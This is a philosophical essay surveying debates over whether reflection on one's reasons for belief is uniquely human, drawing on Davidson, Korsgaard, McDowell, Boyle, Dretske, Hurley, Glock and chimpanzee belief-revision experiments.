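# Whether only humans reflect on their reasons for belief

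## Believing for a reason and thinking about the reason

Adult humans can ask whether their reasons for a belief are good ones. Someone who expects rain can consider what that expectation is based on, such as a forecast or the look of the sky, and how much weight it deserves. Aristotle, Aquinas, Descartes and Kant all held that rationality separates humans from other animals, and Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, describe this as still the dominant view in philosophy. Comparative psychologists, who study the minds of different species, are much more willing to call animals rational. Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, concluded that chimpanzees evaluate conflicting evidence "within a reflective process". The disagreement is partly about what animals and young children do, and partly due to the two disciplines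 using "rational" and "reflective" in different senses.

### Evidence and two ways of responding to it

Suppose a woman hears a rattle when someone shakes a closed box. Food has rattled in such boxes before, so she comes to believe that this one contains food. The rattle is her evidence, or reason for belief, meaning a fact or experience that counts in favour of believing something. Reasons for action have the same structure. *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons* (Niederl and Virányi, 2026) gives the example of a burning building, where the fire is a reason to leave. *The Activity of Reason*, by the philosopher Christine Korsgaard, likewise describes reasons as considerations that count in favour of belief or action.

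Philosophers disagree about whether evidence consists of the believer's mental states (the experience of hearing a rattle) or of facts outside her (the box did rattle). The phrase "fact or experience" allows for both views. On either view, she can be wrong about her evidence. If she is confident that the colour of the box is a sign of food, but colour has nothing to do with it, the colour is still not a reason to believe there is food inside.

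She may form her belief without thinking about the rattle. She hears it, expects food and reaches for the box. This is unreflective responsiveness, which means forming or changing a belief because of the evidence without thinking about the evidence as evidence. Melis and Monsó imagine a thirsty gazelle that scans a waterhole, detects no predator and comes to believe that it is safe to drink. When it then hears a rustle in the bushes, it drops the belief and runs. To explain this, we need to suppose that the gazelle is sensitive to the rustle, but not that it has any opinion about how well rustles indicate predators.

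Reflective responsiveness means identifying something as evidence and assessing in thought how well it supports a belief. Melis and Monsó take both parts of this definition from Korsgaard's book *Fellow Creatures* (2018). In their example, Bill believes that the next rail strike will not go ahead. When asked why, he says BBC radio reported that the workers have won their demands. Bill has identified this news as evidence, and he understands that it makes a strike much less likely. In her *Reply to MacLean, Schapiro, and Wallace*, Korsgaard applies the same idea to conduct, describing human beings as able to evaluate what moves them to act and to change what they do accordingly.

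Bill's answer expresses a thought of the form "I believe this because of that". This is a metarepresentation, a thought about another thought. One of the main disputes is whether all reflection on reasons takes this form.

Nobody in the debate requires people to reflect every time they form a belief. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, count a belief as reflectively justified if the believer could identify and evaluate the evidence for it afterwards, even if the belief arose automatically. So an adult who reaches for the box without thinking may still have a reflectively justified belief if she could answer the question "why do you think there is food in it?" A creature that could never assess its evidence would have at most unreflective beliefs.

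### Defeaters

The woman can lose her reason for believing there is food in the box in two ways. She might look inside and find the box empty, in which case she should believe it contains no food. Or she might learn, without seeing inside, that a stone made the noise. The box might still contain food that makes no sound, such as a piece of bread, but the rattle no longer gives her a reason to think so. Unless she has other evidence, she should suspend judgement or at least become less confident.

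Philosophers call information that removes the support for a belief a defeater. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021) has an everyday example: you take a spoonful from a bowl with "sugar" written on it, and the taste of your coffee tells you that the bowl held salt. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Knowledge and Justification* (1974), distinguished two kinds of defeater. An overriding defeater is evidence that one's belief is false, so that one should believe the opposite. The empty box is an overriding defeater, and so is the salty coffee. An undermining defeater is evidence that one's grounds for a belief are bad, which does not itself show that the belief is false. The stone is an undermining defeater. (Many philosophers say "rebutting" for overriding and "undercutting" for undermining.)

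The stock example is a wall that looks red. Moretti and Piazza, in *Defeaters in current epistemology*, imagine that the painter tells you the wall is white, which overrides your belief that it is red, or that you notice a red light shining on it, which undermines that belief. Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, points out that a red surface under red light is still red. When you notice the light, you learn that you can't tell by looking, in these conditions, whether the surface is red or white.

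Pollock later defined an undermining defeater more exactly, as a reason to doubt that one would be having a certain experience unless the belief were true. Before the woman learned about the stone, she could treat the rattle as a noise she would hear only if there were food in the box. Afterwards, she would expect to hear it whether or not there was any food. If she had learned instead that there was a leaf in the box, nothing would have changed, because a leaf does not rattle and so would not explain the noise.

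The conference abstract *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) describes an experiment in which chimpanzees first chose a location because of a rattle. The experimenter then revealed either a stone or a leaf. The leaf lets the researchers check whether an animal changes its choice merely because a new object has appeared.

The rattle and the sight of the empty box are first-order evidence, which is evidence about the world, in this case about what is in the box. The stone is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about the quality of other evidence, in this case the rattle. (The chimpanzee researchers call this second-order evidence.) Niederl and Virányi imagine a clearer case, in which Amy says it is raining. If you look outside and see that it is dry, you have first-order evidence that she is wrong. If you learn that Amy is unreliable, you learn that her word is weaker evidence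 than you thought, but you learn nothing about the weather. Higher-order evidence can also be favourable. If the woman found out that only food ever rattles in these boxes, her confidence ought to go up.

The stone is a messier case than Amy because it can also be first-order evidence against food. A person or a chimpanzee might reason, or simply learn, that boxes containing stones tend not to contain food, and respond to the stone without considering the quality of the rattle. We therefore cannot tell which response an animal has made just from the fact that the stone is called an undermining defeater. Melis and Monsó concentrate on defeaters with explicitly evaluative content, such as "this source is unreliable", because they argue that responding properly to such a defeater already requires both marks of reflection.

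Philosophers also disagree about whether undermining depends on having beliefs about one's own beliefs. Scott Sturgeon argues that it does. On his account, the stone would count against the woman's belief only if she also had some belief about its basis, for example that the rattle is why she believes there is food. McGrath, in *Undercutting Defeat*, agrees that Pollock's account faces problems for beliefs that do not rest on inference, but defends it for beliefs that do. The woman infers food from a noise, so on McGrath's view the stone could defeat her justification without any such higher-order belief. Both philosophers are discussing when a person loses justification, not what goes on in her head. Still, if McGrath is right, we cannot assume that a creature that rightly loses confidence on seeing the stone is thinking about its own thoughts.

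### Other senses of "rational"

Scientists often call animals rational without meaning that they respond to evidence, reflectively or otherwise. Behaviour is economically rational, in the terminology of the biologist Alex Kacelnik, if it maximises some expected utility. The foraging of starlings is a well-studied case. Bautista, Tinbergen and Kacelnik (2001), in *To walk or to fly?*, let starlings obtain food either by walking, which costs little energy and yields little, or by flying, which costs more and yields more. They fixed the amount of flying at eleven different values, and for each value they adjusted the amount of walking until the birds showed no preference. The results fitted net energy gain per unit of time better than gross gain or the ratio of gain to expenditure. (The birds also spent much of the available time not foraging at all, which none of the three measures could explain.)

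Melis and Monsó object that the standard for economic rationality is too easy to meet. The workings of a digestive system could qualify, and so could the behaviour of an addict who maximises drug intake. Biological rationality is narrower because it requires behaviour to serve survival or fitness, but by that standard plants are rational too. In 1971 Daniel Dennett proposed a still broader standard, the "intentional stance", under which anything whose behaviour we can usefully describe in terms of beliefs and desires can be assessed as rational. A thermostat qualifies because we can describe it as believing that the room is at a certain temperature and wanting to keep that temperature within limits.

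The claim that only humans are rational is obviously false in any of these senses. Philosophers who make it are instead talking about how an individual arrives at beliefs and actions from its own point of view. Melis and Monsó explain this by distinguishing levels of explanation. When we explain that someone caught a ball because she saw where it was and wanted to catch it, we give a personal-level explanation, in terms of her psychological states. When we explain one particular movement of a muscle in her arm, we give a sub-personal explanation, which mentions nerves and tissue rather than her beliefs and desires. We could also explain her ability to move in this way by natural selection, which Melis and Monsó call a supra-personal explanation.

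The same levels apply to the woman with the box. The signals that travel from her ear to her brain are sub-personal. We explain her action at the personal level when we say that she reached for the box because she believed there was food in it, and at this level we can ask whether she had a good reason. Starlings may well have beliefs about food, but an account of their foraging in terms of energy does not depend on whether they do.

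Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* illustrates unreflective responsiveness to evidence with an amoeba that follows chemical signals towards food. The amoeba is a poor example of what Melis and Monsó mean by the term, because they mean a way of forming beliefs, and the amoeba's movement gives us no reason to think it has any. The gazelle is a better example, although some philosophers, including Donald Davidson, deny that even gazelles have beliefs. Most comparative psychologists assume that animals do.

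Melis and Blakey also set aside rationality in the sense of having consistent attitudes or following the laws of probability. If the woman had formed her belief about the food on a whim, her beliefs might still have been consistent, but she would have had no reason for this one.

### Reflection and slow thinking

Psychologists often use "reflection" to mean careful, effortful thinking, as opposed to quick, automatic judgement. The standard measure is the cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016) write in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* that it is meant to measure how readily people override an intuitive wrong answer and work out the correct one. In one puzzle of this type, you are running a race and pass the person in 2nd place, and you have to say what place you are in now. Many people first think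 of 1st place, but the correct answer is 2nd.

Melis and Blakey use this puzzle to show that effortful thinking and reflection on reasons are different things. To get the answer right, a person might think that whoever is just behind the 2nd runner is in 3rd place, and that a runner in 3rd place who passes the one in front becomes 2nd. This reasoning takes some self-control, but it is all about runners and their positions. The person does not have to consider whether her evidence supports "2nd" better than "1st". The psychological distinction concerns how the mind processes a problem, while reflection on reasons, in the sense that matters here, depends on what a thought is about. Such reflection need not be slow, since "that was only a stone" can be an instant thought about the worth of the rattle as evidence.

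The test also partly measures facility with numbers, which limits its use. Thomson and Oppenheimer cite studies in which scores correlated with numerical ability at between 0.31 and 0.51. They also cite Sinayev and Peters, who found that numerical ability accounted for the test's success in predicting good decisions and that a tendency to reject the intuitive answer added no predictive power. Thomson and Oppenheimer used trick questions and brain teasers they found online to build an alternative test that relies less on arithmetic. This test may well be a better measure of the tendency to override an intuition, but it comes no closer to measuring whether people assess their reasons.

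### Four positions

There are four main positions on how reflection is related to rationality and where it comes from.

- Korsgaard, John McDowell and Matthew Boyle defend reflectivism, the view that a belief is rational only if the believer is able to identify and assess the reasons for it, and they hold that this ability makes human minds different in kind from those of other animals.
- Hilary Kornblith, Hans-Johann Glock and Susan Hurley hold that rationality does not depend on reflection, so that an animal can, as Hurley argues in *Making sense of animals*, have reasons for what it does in particular contexts even though it lacks full conceptual abilities.
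- Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, and separately Michael Tomasello, trace reflection to social life, and argue that humans came to think about reasons because they had to communicate and cooperate with one another.
- Melis, Monsó and Blakey defend a continuity view, on which reflective and unreflective minds share the same basic capacities and differ in degree, and they think that simple forms of reflection may appear in young children and some animals that cannot put their reasons into words.

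## The view that reflection makes human minds different in kind

Korsgaard, McDowell and Boyle accept that animals can be clever, but deny that an animal ever judges whether it has good reason for what it believes. They think the ability to do this changes how humans perceive and desire, as well as how they reason. Donald Davidson went further and held that a creature that cannot think about beliefs has no beliefs at all.

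### Davidson's argument from surprise

Davidson's claim is about propositional attitudes, states such as believing, hoping or intending that something is so. In *Rational Animals* (1982), he defines a rational animal as one that has such attitudes, however confused or unjustified they are. In this sense, dogs are rational if they believe anything.

Norman Malcolm thought that dogs obviously have beliefs. In his story, a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog misses this and barks up into the oak, pawing at the trunk. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson (1975) discussed Malcolm's dog in *Thought and Talk*, where it chases a squirrel, and granted that we find it easy to credit the dog with such a belief. But he finds it hard to say which belief it is. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree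 in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight. Davidson can hardly make sense of asking whether the dog believes one and not the other. He adds that nobody can think of something as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow and that they burn, and that we have no idea how to tell whether a dog has these.

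This leaves room for simpler thoughts than ours. The dog might pick out the oak merely as the thing the cat ran up. Melis and Monsó point out that an animal's concepts need not match the words we use for them, and that careful experiments can still track what the animal has in mind. Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, finds Davidson's points about concepts and networks of belief valuable, but concludes that animals can have thoughts of a simple kind. Davidson himself said that these points suggest only that there probably can't be much thought without language. For the stronger conclusion he offered a further "argument" (the quotation marks are his), which goes roughly like this:

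1. A creature has beliefs only if it can be surprised.
2. To be surprised, it must notice a contrast between what it believed and what it now believes, and so come to believe that its earlier belief was false.
3. So a creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
4. A belief is a state that can be true or false, so anyone with the concept of belief has the idea of a world that is independent of what she believes.
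5. A creature can acquire that idea only by communicating with others in language.
6. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

Davidson illustrates surprise with an example in which he believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A creature without beliefs could be startled, but Davidson is surprised, because he realises that he was wrong about the coin. He claims that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without sometimes being surprised in this way. He does not claim that people think about their beliefs whenever they have them.

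But coming to believe that there is no coin is different from coming to believe that one's earlier belief was false. Davidson himself separates the two, saying first that anyone with a belief could change her mind and then that surprise involves "a further step". It is unclear why every believer must be able to take that step. The woman who expected food in the box and finds it empty may think "I was wrong". Or she may feel a jolt because what she sees does not match what she expected, think "no food here" and search elsewhere. To feel the jolt, she must have an expectation, but she need not think about expectations. If surprise is just the jolt, then plausibly all believers can feel it, but it does not require the concept of belief. If surprise is the thought "I was wrong", it does require that concept, but Davidson has given no reason to think that all believers can have this thought.

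Adina Roskies makes a similar charge against the argument as a whole. She distinguishes several possible meanings of "concept of belief" and contends that the argument is unsound on each of them. The premises are all true only if the phrase changes meaning from one premise to another, and then the conclusion does not follow. If having the concept means fully understanding that beliefs can be false, young children are a problem, because we credit them with beliefs before they clearly understand this. If it means something less, such as distinguishing how things look from how they are, a creature might well be able to do this without language.

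Davidson supported the step to language with an analogy rather than a proof. Someone bolted to one spot cannot work out how far away things are, because that takes bearings from two places. Similarly, two speakers who respond to the same object, and to each other, can arrive at the idea of how the object really is. This may be one way to get the idea of objective truth, but Davidson admitted that he did not know how to show that it is the only way. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls his defence of both main steps "overly compressed and unconvincing".

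In *Awareness of Belief*, Butterfill questions whether thinking about beliefs requires an idea of objective truth. Suppose Tom thinks it isn't raining and is aware that Molly thinks it is. If he could be aware that their beliefs differ without understanding that one of the beliefs must be false, he could think about beliefs in a way that doesn't depend on an idea of objective truth. Davidson could not then use that idea to show that thinking about beliefs requires language.

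Davidson replies to the point that we explain and predict what dogs do by crediting them with beliefs. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might best explain a missile's path by supposing that it wants to destroy an aeroplane, and would be justified but wrong. We know better because we know that people with that desire designed the missile. Nobody designed the dog, however, and Davidson concedes that animals behave far more like humans than missiles do and that we often have no better explanation of their behaviour. The example shows that a useful explanation can be false, but it gives us no reason to think that explaining dogs' behaviour by their beliefs is a case of this.

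### Stepping back from a perception or desire

Korsgaard allows animals much more than Davidson does. In *Self-Constitution* (2009) and *Fellow Creatures*, she describes animals as perceiving the world, wanting things and acting intelligently. What they lack, in her view, is awareness of the grounds of their beliefs and actions as grounds. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A self-conscious creature is aware that a perception inclines it to believe something, or that a desire inclines it to do something.
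2. It can therefore step back from the inclination and ask whether the perception or desire is a good reason.
3. Once it can ask this, the inclination alone no longer settles what it will believe or do. It has to decide whether the reason is good enough.
4. A creature without self-consciousness cannot ask, so its perceptions and desires move it without any judgement on its part about whether they should.
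5. So only a self-conscious creature believes and acts for reasons in the full sense.

Korsgaard wrote in 1996 that "the reflective mind cannot settle for perception and desire", because it needs a reason. A woman who hears a rattle can notice that the noise makes her expect food, and ask whether the rattle is a good enough reason to expect it. On Korsgaard's view, a chimpanzee that hears the same rattle just expects food.

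Korsgaard's account describes what a reflective mind needs, but it does not show that a creature that never steps back has no reasons. The gazelle at the waterhole changes its mind when it hears the rustle, so it isn't stuck with its first impression. Korsgaard could answer that the strongest impression still controls it. But in an animal with long experience of rustles, the strength of the impression may depend on how reliably the rustle indicates predators. Korsgaard needs a further argument that this falls short of responding to reasons.

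McDowell tries to supply one. In *Mind and World* (1994), he writes of an obligation to reflect on whether the links we rely on, when we adjust our beliefs to experience, really are rational. He later explained the underlying distinction with the example of an animal that runs from danger. The argument can take this form:

1. An animal that runs from danger responds to something that is in fact a reason to run.
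2. To respond to the danger as a reason (to respond to reasons "as such", in McDowell's phrase), it would have to be able to step back from its inclination to run and consider whether the danger is reason enough.
3. This requires concepts that people acquire as they grow up into a language.
4. A creature is answerable for its beliefs only if it can respond to reasons as such.
5. So animals, which have no language, are not answerable for their beliefs and are not rational in the sense that humans are.

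Robert Brandom similarly ties rational belief to the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

Melis and Monsó think that an animal can treat its evidence as a reason without representing it as one, as the gazelle does with the rustle. McDowell could accept this description and say that the gazelle responds to reasons, just not to reasons as such. Part of the disagreement is then about which of these to call "rational". But the woman and the gazelle really do differ in accountability. We can ask the woman to defend her belief and criticise her if she can't, whereas it makes no sense to criticise the gazelle. This does not make the gazelle's belief less well supported, because if a rustle is good evidence of a predator, it is so whether or not the creature that hears it can say so.

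### Why the ability is enough

If reflectivists required actual reflection, and not just the ability to reflect, the many beliefs that people form automatically would not count as rational. Reflectivists would also face a regress. If the woman's belief about the food were rational only once she had judged the rattle to be good evidence, that judgement would need to be rational too, so she would have to assess her grounds for it, and so on without end. Requiring only the ability avoids this regress, because she can consider any of these questions when it arises without having answered them all beforehand.

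But it is hard to see how the woman's ability to reflect could make a difference to her belief when she isn't using it. Suppose that she and a chimpanzee both hear the rattle, expect food and reach for the box without another thought. If exactly the same thing happened in both of them, her belief would seem no more rational than the chimpanzee's. The only difference would be that she could reflect on her reasons afterwards.

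*Additive Theories of Rationality* (Boyle 2016) distinguishes two views of the human mind. Additive theories first describe perception and desire without mentioning the capacity to reflect on reasons, then add reflection as a separate capacity that monitors and regulates them. A transformative theory, which Boyle favours, holds that having reason changes what it is to perceive and to want, so a person and an animal looking at the same thing perceive it in different ways. In McDowell's version, human perception has conceptual content, which animal perception lacks. A person who looks into an empty box sees that it is empty, and can use this as a premise.

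Boyle has two arguments against additive theories, and he compares them to classic problems for Descartes's view that mind and body are separate things. The first concerns how reflection and perception interact:

1. According to additive theories, perception is what it is independently of the capacity to reflect.
2. If so, all that perception can pass on to reflection is an inclination to believe something, which reflection then allows or blocks.
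3. But a person who sees food in a box has a reason to believe that there is food in it, and not just an inclination that she finds in herself.
4. So additive theories cannot explain how perception gives a reflective person her reasons.

The other concerns the unity of the person:

1. According to additive theories, reflection oversees perceptions and desires that could be just the same without it.
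2. Someone who oversees such states stands to them as a keeper stands to an animal.
3. But a person who reflects on what she sees and wants thinks of it as what *I* see and what *I* want.
4. So additive theories cannot explain why she is entitled to think of the creature that sees and wants as "I" and not as "it".

In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward applies Boyle's complaint to theories that base the mind on bodily skill, because many of them treat reasoning as a separate layer on top of skills for dealing with the environment.

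The interaction problem is serious for someone who thinks that perception by itself produces only urges, but most defenders of animal rationality do not think this. *Transformative Theories of Rationality* objects that theories like Boyle's fail to distinguish the epistemic side of perception from the reflective side. If seeing food already gives an animal grounds to believe that there is food, those grounds are present before anyone reflects, and reflection only has to recognise them. The paper also argues that if animals do not perceive in exactly the sense we do, they do not perceive at all, which is very hard to accept. A transformative theorist can answer that perception is one kind of capacity with several forms, much as plants and animals both take in nourishment although only animals go looking for it. This answer shows that human perception could differ in form, but not that it does.

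The unity problem is harder to dismiss. An additive theorist can say that the same animal both sees and reflects, and that "I" refers to that animal. Boyle could accept this and still ask how the woman knows, without having to find out, that she is the one who sees the food.

Eric Marcus gives a different reason for building self-awareness into belief. In *Belief, Inference, and the Self-Conscious Mind* (2021), he starts from the fact that nobody can hold two plainly contradictory beliefs in mind together. He argues that this is because to believe something is to endorse it knowingly, so anyone who has a belief also knows that they have it. But the inability may have a simpler source. A creature will reach into a box if it expects food there and won't if it expects none. Since it can't do both, it might be unable to combine the two beliefs even if it were unaware of them.

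### Boyle's later view

In *Transparency and Reflection* (2024), Boyle still holds that human belief is self-conscious, but he now describes a more primitive kind of self-consciousness. He takes beliefs to be answers to questions that the believer can understand and consider. When someone judges that there is food in a box, she treats the question as closed and is thereby implicitly aware of her belief, even if she lacks the concept of belief. Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, notes that Boyle now thinks someone can be rational without being reflective, because the ability to reflect is a further accomplishment. Roessler calls this a striking "additive" element in an otherwise transformative theory.

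He thinks it causes trouble for Boyle's account of how we know our own minds. Suppose an expert says there will soon be a third world war. Asked how she knows she believes this, she replies that her statements are usually good evidence of her beliefs. Boyle remarks that he would want to speak "to the believer herself, not just to her biographer". We do not normally discover our beliefs from evidence in this way. But if the implicit awareness Boyle describes amounts to knowing that one has the belief, it seems to require the concept of belief, which Boyle denies. If it falls short of this, it looks like a basis for finding out what one believes, much as the expert's statements are for her.

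Roessler suggests dropping the claim that implicit awareness involves no psychological concepts. Someone who is absorbed in counting cigarettes, in an example adapted from Sartre, is not thinking about himself, but if you ask what he is doing he can tell you straight away. On Roessler's proposal, his implicit awareness consists in this ability. (He calls the proposal "modest reflectivism", but he means a theory of self-knowledge and not the view about rational belief discussed here.)

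Roessler's version stays closer to the earlier picture, in which rational creatures can think about their own minds. Boyle's version makes the line between humans and animals harder to draw. If a thinker can be rational before she has the concept of belief, an animal that lacks the concept may still be rational. Boyle therefore has to rely on the claim that only humans consider questions and answer them. A chimpanzee that peers into a box before choosing it appears to be trying to find something out, and Boyle would need to explain why this does not count as considering a question.

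### How a child could change from one kind of mind to the other

Every adult human was once an infant who could not assess reasons. If reflective minds differ in kind from unreflective ones, every adult's mind has changed from one kind to the other. Melis and Blakey argue that reflectivists must explain this change in a way that preserves the difference in kind.

Davidson doubted that anyone could explain how a child comes to think. In *The Emergence of Thought*, he argues that beliefs, desires and intentions depend on one another for their content, so they cannot appear one at a time. We can describe an infant's movements or brain, and we can describe a person's thoughts, but we lack words for what comes in between. "I am thankful that I am not in the field of developmental psychology," Davidson wrote. He did identify a precondition for thought, though not how a child gets from there to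 thinking. Two creatures must react to the same thing and to each other, so that each can come to expect the thing from the other's reaction and sometimes find that the expectation fails. Monkeys that respond to one another's alarm calls react in this way to a shared thing and to each other, yet Davidson denies that they have beliefs.

McDowell appeals to upbringing, in which children learn a language from adults and, with it, what counts as a reason for what. Upbringing is surely part of the explanation, but it does not explain what makes a child able to learn from correction. When a child hears a noise and a parent says "no, that was only a stone", she can learn something about evidence only if she can already connect the stone with the noise and let this affect what she expects. A child who can do that is responding to evidence before she can reflect on it, and Melis and Blakey's continuity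 account of the transition begins at this point.

Reflectivists can reply that a change in kind may be gradual. People learn to read gradually, for example, but it changes how they see. A literate adult who looks at a stop sign can hardly help seeing a word, while a toddler sees only shapes. The comparison makes the transformative theory easier to believe. But we can explain how children learn to read by describing what they could already do, such as telling shapes apart and recognising spoken words. A comparable explanation of how they learn to reflect would have to start from abilities children have before they can reflect. The more those abilities resemble responding to evidence, the less reason there is to say that the child's mind has changed in kind.

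Boyle's 2024 view splits the change into two steps. A child could first become able to consider and answer questions, and later acquire the concept of belief and begin to reflect. This makes the second step easier to understand, but the first is still a change from a nonrational mind to a rational one.

### What behaviour could show

Maria Alvarez (2022) argues that responding to reasons requires some capacity for thinking about what is right or good, and she challenges defenders of animal rationality to show that animals have it. It is unclear what an animal would have to do to prove a reflectivist wrong. A dog that runs out of a burning building is responding to the fire, and it may also be responding to the fire as a reason to leave. It would run in either case, so its running doesn't show whether it sees the fire as a reason.

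Niederl and Virányi divide the challenge into two questions: whether animals can grasp that a fact favours a response, and when their behaviour entitles us to say that they have. They set a fairly low bar for grasping this. The animal does not need the concept of a reason. It is enough that the facts competently attract it to the response they favour, and that this explains what it does. They defend the low bar by pointing out that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring when responding to a reason. Paul Boghossian admits this too, although he defends a demanding view of inference.

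The most promising answer to the second question uses undermining defeaters. If you trust Amy's word about the rain less once you learn that she is unreliable, you seem to be responding to a change in how strongly her word supports the belief. If an animal did the same, its behaviour would be much harder to explain as a response to the bare facts. But animals usually have to discover that a source is unreliable by following it and finding no food. An animal that then stops following the source may have judged it to be poor evidence, or may have stopped associating it with food.

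People can meet Alvarez's challenge more easily, by telling us that they left because of the fire. Animals and infants cannot, so a test that relied on such answers would exclude them whatever they were thinking. Niederl and Virányi adopt Simon Fitzpatrick's principle that we should not accept an explanation of an animal's behaviour if the evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to a rival, whether the rival credits the animal with more understanding or less. When a dog's behaviour fits both explanations, we should conclude neither that it grasps its reasons nor that it responds only to the facts.

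## The view that rationality does not depend on reflection

Opponents of the reflectivists deny that believing or acting for a reason, in the full sense, requires being able to think about that reason. Several of them have tried to show that animals act for reasons of their own without having any thoughts about those reasons. Hilary Kornblith argues that humans owe much less to reflection than philosophers have supposed.

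### Acting because of what one thinks

In *Minimal Rationality* (2006), Fred Dretske argues that a creature does something for a reason, good or bad, only if what it thinks explains why it does it. Much useful behaviour does not meet this condition. People blink when something flies towards their eyes, but not because of anything they think about the object. They blink even at the hand of a friend they trust not to hit them.

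A bird eats a poisonous butterfly, gets sick, and from then on avoids butterflies with the same markings. According to Dretske's theory in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), some state of the bird's brain registers these markings, and the sickness connects that state to avoidance. The state gains control over the bird's behaviour because it indicates a butterfly of the kind that made the bird sick. Seeing the butterfly triggers the avoidance, while the bird's own history explains why the sight has that effect. By contrast, the history of the species explains the blink, since natural selection linked eye and eyelid long before the person was born.

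The bird will also avoid a harmless species that looks the same. It is then wrong about the butterfly, but it still acts on what it thinks, which is all that minimal rationality requires. This requirement excludes plants and thermostats, but almost any animal that learns to avoid a food that made it ill would meet it, and psychologists usually explain such learning by association. Dretske's test does not show whether the bird could weigh one piece of evidence against another.

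### Reasons that apply in one part of life

Hurley denies that acting for a reason requires "inferential promiscuity", the freedom to reuse the parts of a thought anywhere. For example, a person who can work out that Ann is taller than Carl, because Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, can use the same pattern of reasoning for prices or distances. Some other philosophers think that having reasons requires general concepts, which can be reused in this way.

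Hurley gives the hypothetical example of a monkey that sees A dominate B and B dominate C. The monkey has never seen A and C together, but it works out that A dominates C and uses this in various ways. The same monkey might be unable to work out that tree A has more fruit than tree C, even if it knows that A has more than B and B has more than C. Evolution could have produced this ability for social life, where it was most valuable, without making it available for foraging. Such a monkey would occupy what Hurley calls an island of practical rationality.

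For a reason to be the animal's own, she requires that the animal be able to pursue one end by different means and use one means for different ends. Experiments with rats that Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson discussed in 1993 show how an animal can partly meet this requirement. Rats press a lever less when pressing no longer produces food, but they keep approaching the place where food normally arrives, even when approaching it prevents the food from coming. When researchers make the rats associate sugar with nausea, the approach declines at once, while the pressing declines only after the rats have encountered the sugar again, so neither behaviour is flexible in every way.

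Hurley also requires that the animal be able to make mistakes. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, but if it stabilises at an odd temperature, nothing about the thermostat alone determines whether it has missed its target or has a different one. An animal's needs and evolutionary history, however, can determine what its behaviour is for. Hurley admits that she has no conclusive argument that this is enough, but she points out that concepts don't obviously help. If a person makes the inference about people but not about trees, we can still ask whether they have misapplied a general rule or correctly followed a narrower one.

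One case Hurley discusses comes from Sarah Boysen's work with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee had to point to one of two dishes of sweets, and the dish it pointed to went to another chimpanzee. The animals kept pointing to the larger amount and so kept losing it. When numerals they had learned replaced the sweets, they pointed to the smaller number. They seemed to act on a good reason only when the choice was presented in symbols. However, the difference may have more to do with self-control than with reasoning, since a chimpanzee might understand which dish to point to but be unable to resist the larger pile.

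In *Charting control-space*, the philosopher Sterelny agrees with Hurley that there are many intermediate cases between a creature of habit and a full intentional agent, but he doubts that everyday psychological terms such as "belief" and "intention" are suitable for describing them. If he is right, asking whether the monkey has a reason may be less useful than describing what controls its behaviour and how flexible that control is.

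Hurley claims only that reasons for action do not require concepts, and is willing to suppose that reasons for belief do. An animal might grasp that something is a bad way to get food without grasping that its eyes are misleading it. So anyone who wants to show that a chimpanzee has good reason to believe there is food in a box needs a separate argument.

### Reasons as facts

Glock (2019), in *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals*, distinguishes the ability to act for reasons from the ability to reflect on them, and argues that higher animals have the former. His case, as Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

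1. A creature acts, and does not merely react, if it can respond to the same stimulus in different ways and if what it takes to be so can vary independently of what it wants.
2. Some animals meet this condition. A pig, for example, looks for mud only when it wants to wallow.
3. A creature that acts in pursuit of its own goals acts for a reason.
4. Reasons are facts and not states of mind. If I take an umbrella because of the rain, my reason is the rain itself and not my belief about it.
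5. So to act in the light of reasons, an animal needs to be aware of facts around it, but not of its own beliefs.

The leopard frog is said to fail the first condition, because it snaps at any black spot it sees, even when the spot is not a fly or the frog is not hungry.

Premise 4 matters because it removes one motive for thinking that reasons require reflection. If my reason were my belief that it is raining, I would have to be aware of that belief to be aware of my reason, but if my reason is the rain, I only have to notice the rain. People can be wrong about the facts they act on, as when someone takes an umbrella because she wrongly thinks it is raining, so Glock speaks of facts as the agent sees them. The German philosopher Geert Keil, in *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, replies that this qualification brings the agent's beliefs back in, and that little then separates Glock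 from Davidson, for whom reasons come from beliefs and desires. Keil is right that people don't act on rain they haven't noticed. But this shows only that the agent must have a belief, not that she must think about that belief.

Glock expects the objection that nobody acts in the light of reasons without being able to reflect on them. He answers that a creature could not develop the ability to reflect on its reasons unless it already had some. This answer succeeds against the view that reflection has to come first. It does not rule out that a child's reasons and her ability to reflect on them develop together, which is closer to McDowell's view of upbringing.

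Glock grants that thinking about reasons as reasons requires some mastery of language. Small children show a partial grasp of the concept of a reason when they answer "why?" with "because". Niederl thinks Glock grants too much. Glock accepts that animals can have concepts without words, and Niederl argues that by the same criteria some animals could have the concept of a reason. He cites experiments suggesting that animals attribute intentions to others. But attributing an intention falls short of judging that a fact supports a belief. In his later article with Virányi, Niederl is more cautious about what existing experiments can establish.

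### Intelligence or rationality

A reflectivist can accept nearly everything that Dretske, Hurley and Glock say about animals and reply that they have described intelligence rather than rationality. According to Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* (2001), an unreflective action can be a reasonable and intelligent way of achieving a purpose, and there can be reasons why it occurs, but the agent need only care about the outcome. Any apparent concern with rationality is "entirely nature's doing". Someone who acts for reasons in the fuller sense is also in a position to care whether what she does is reasonable.

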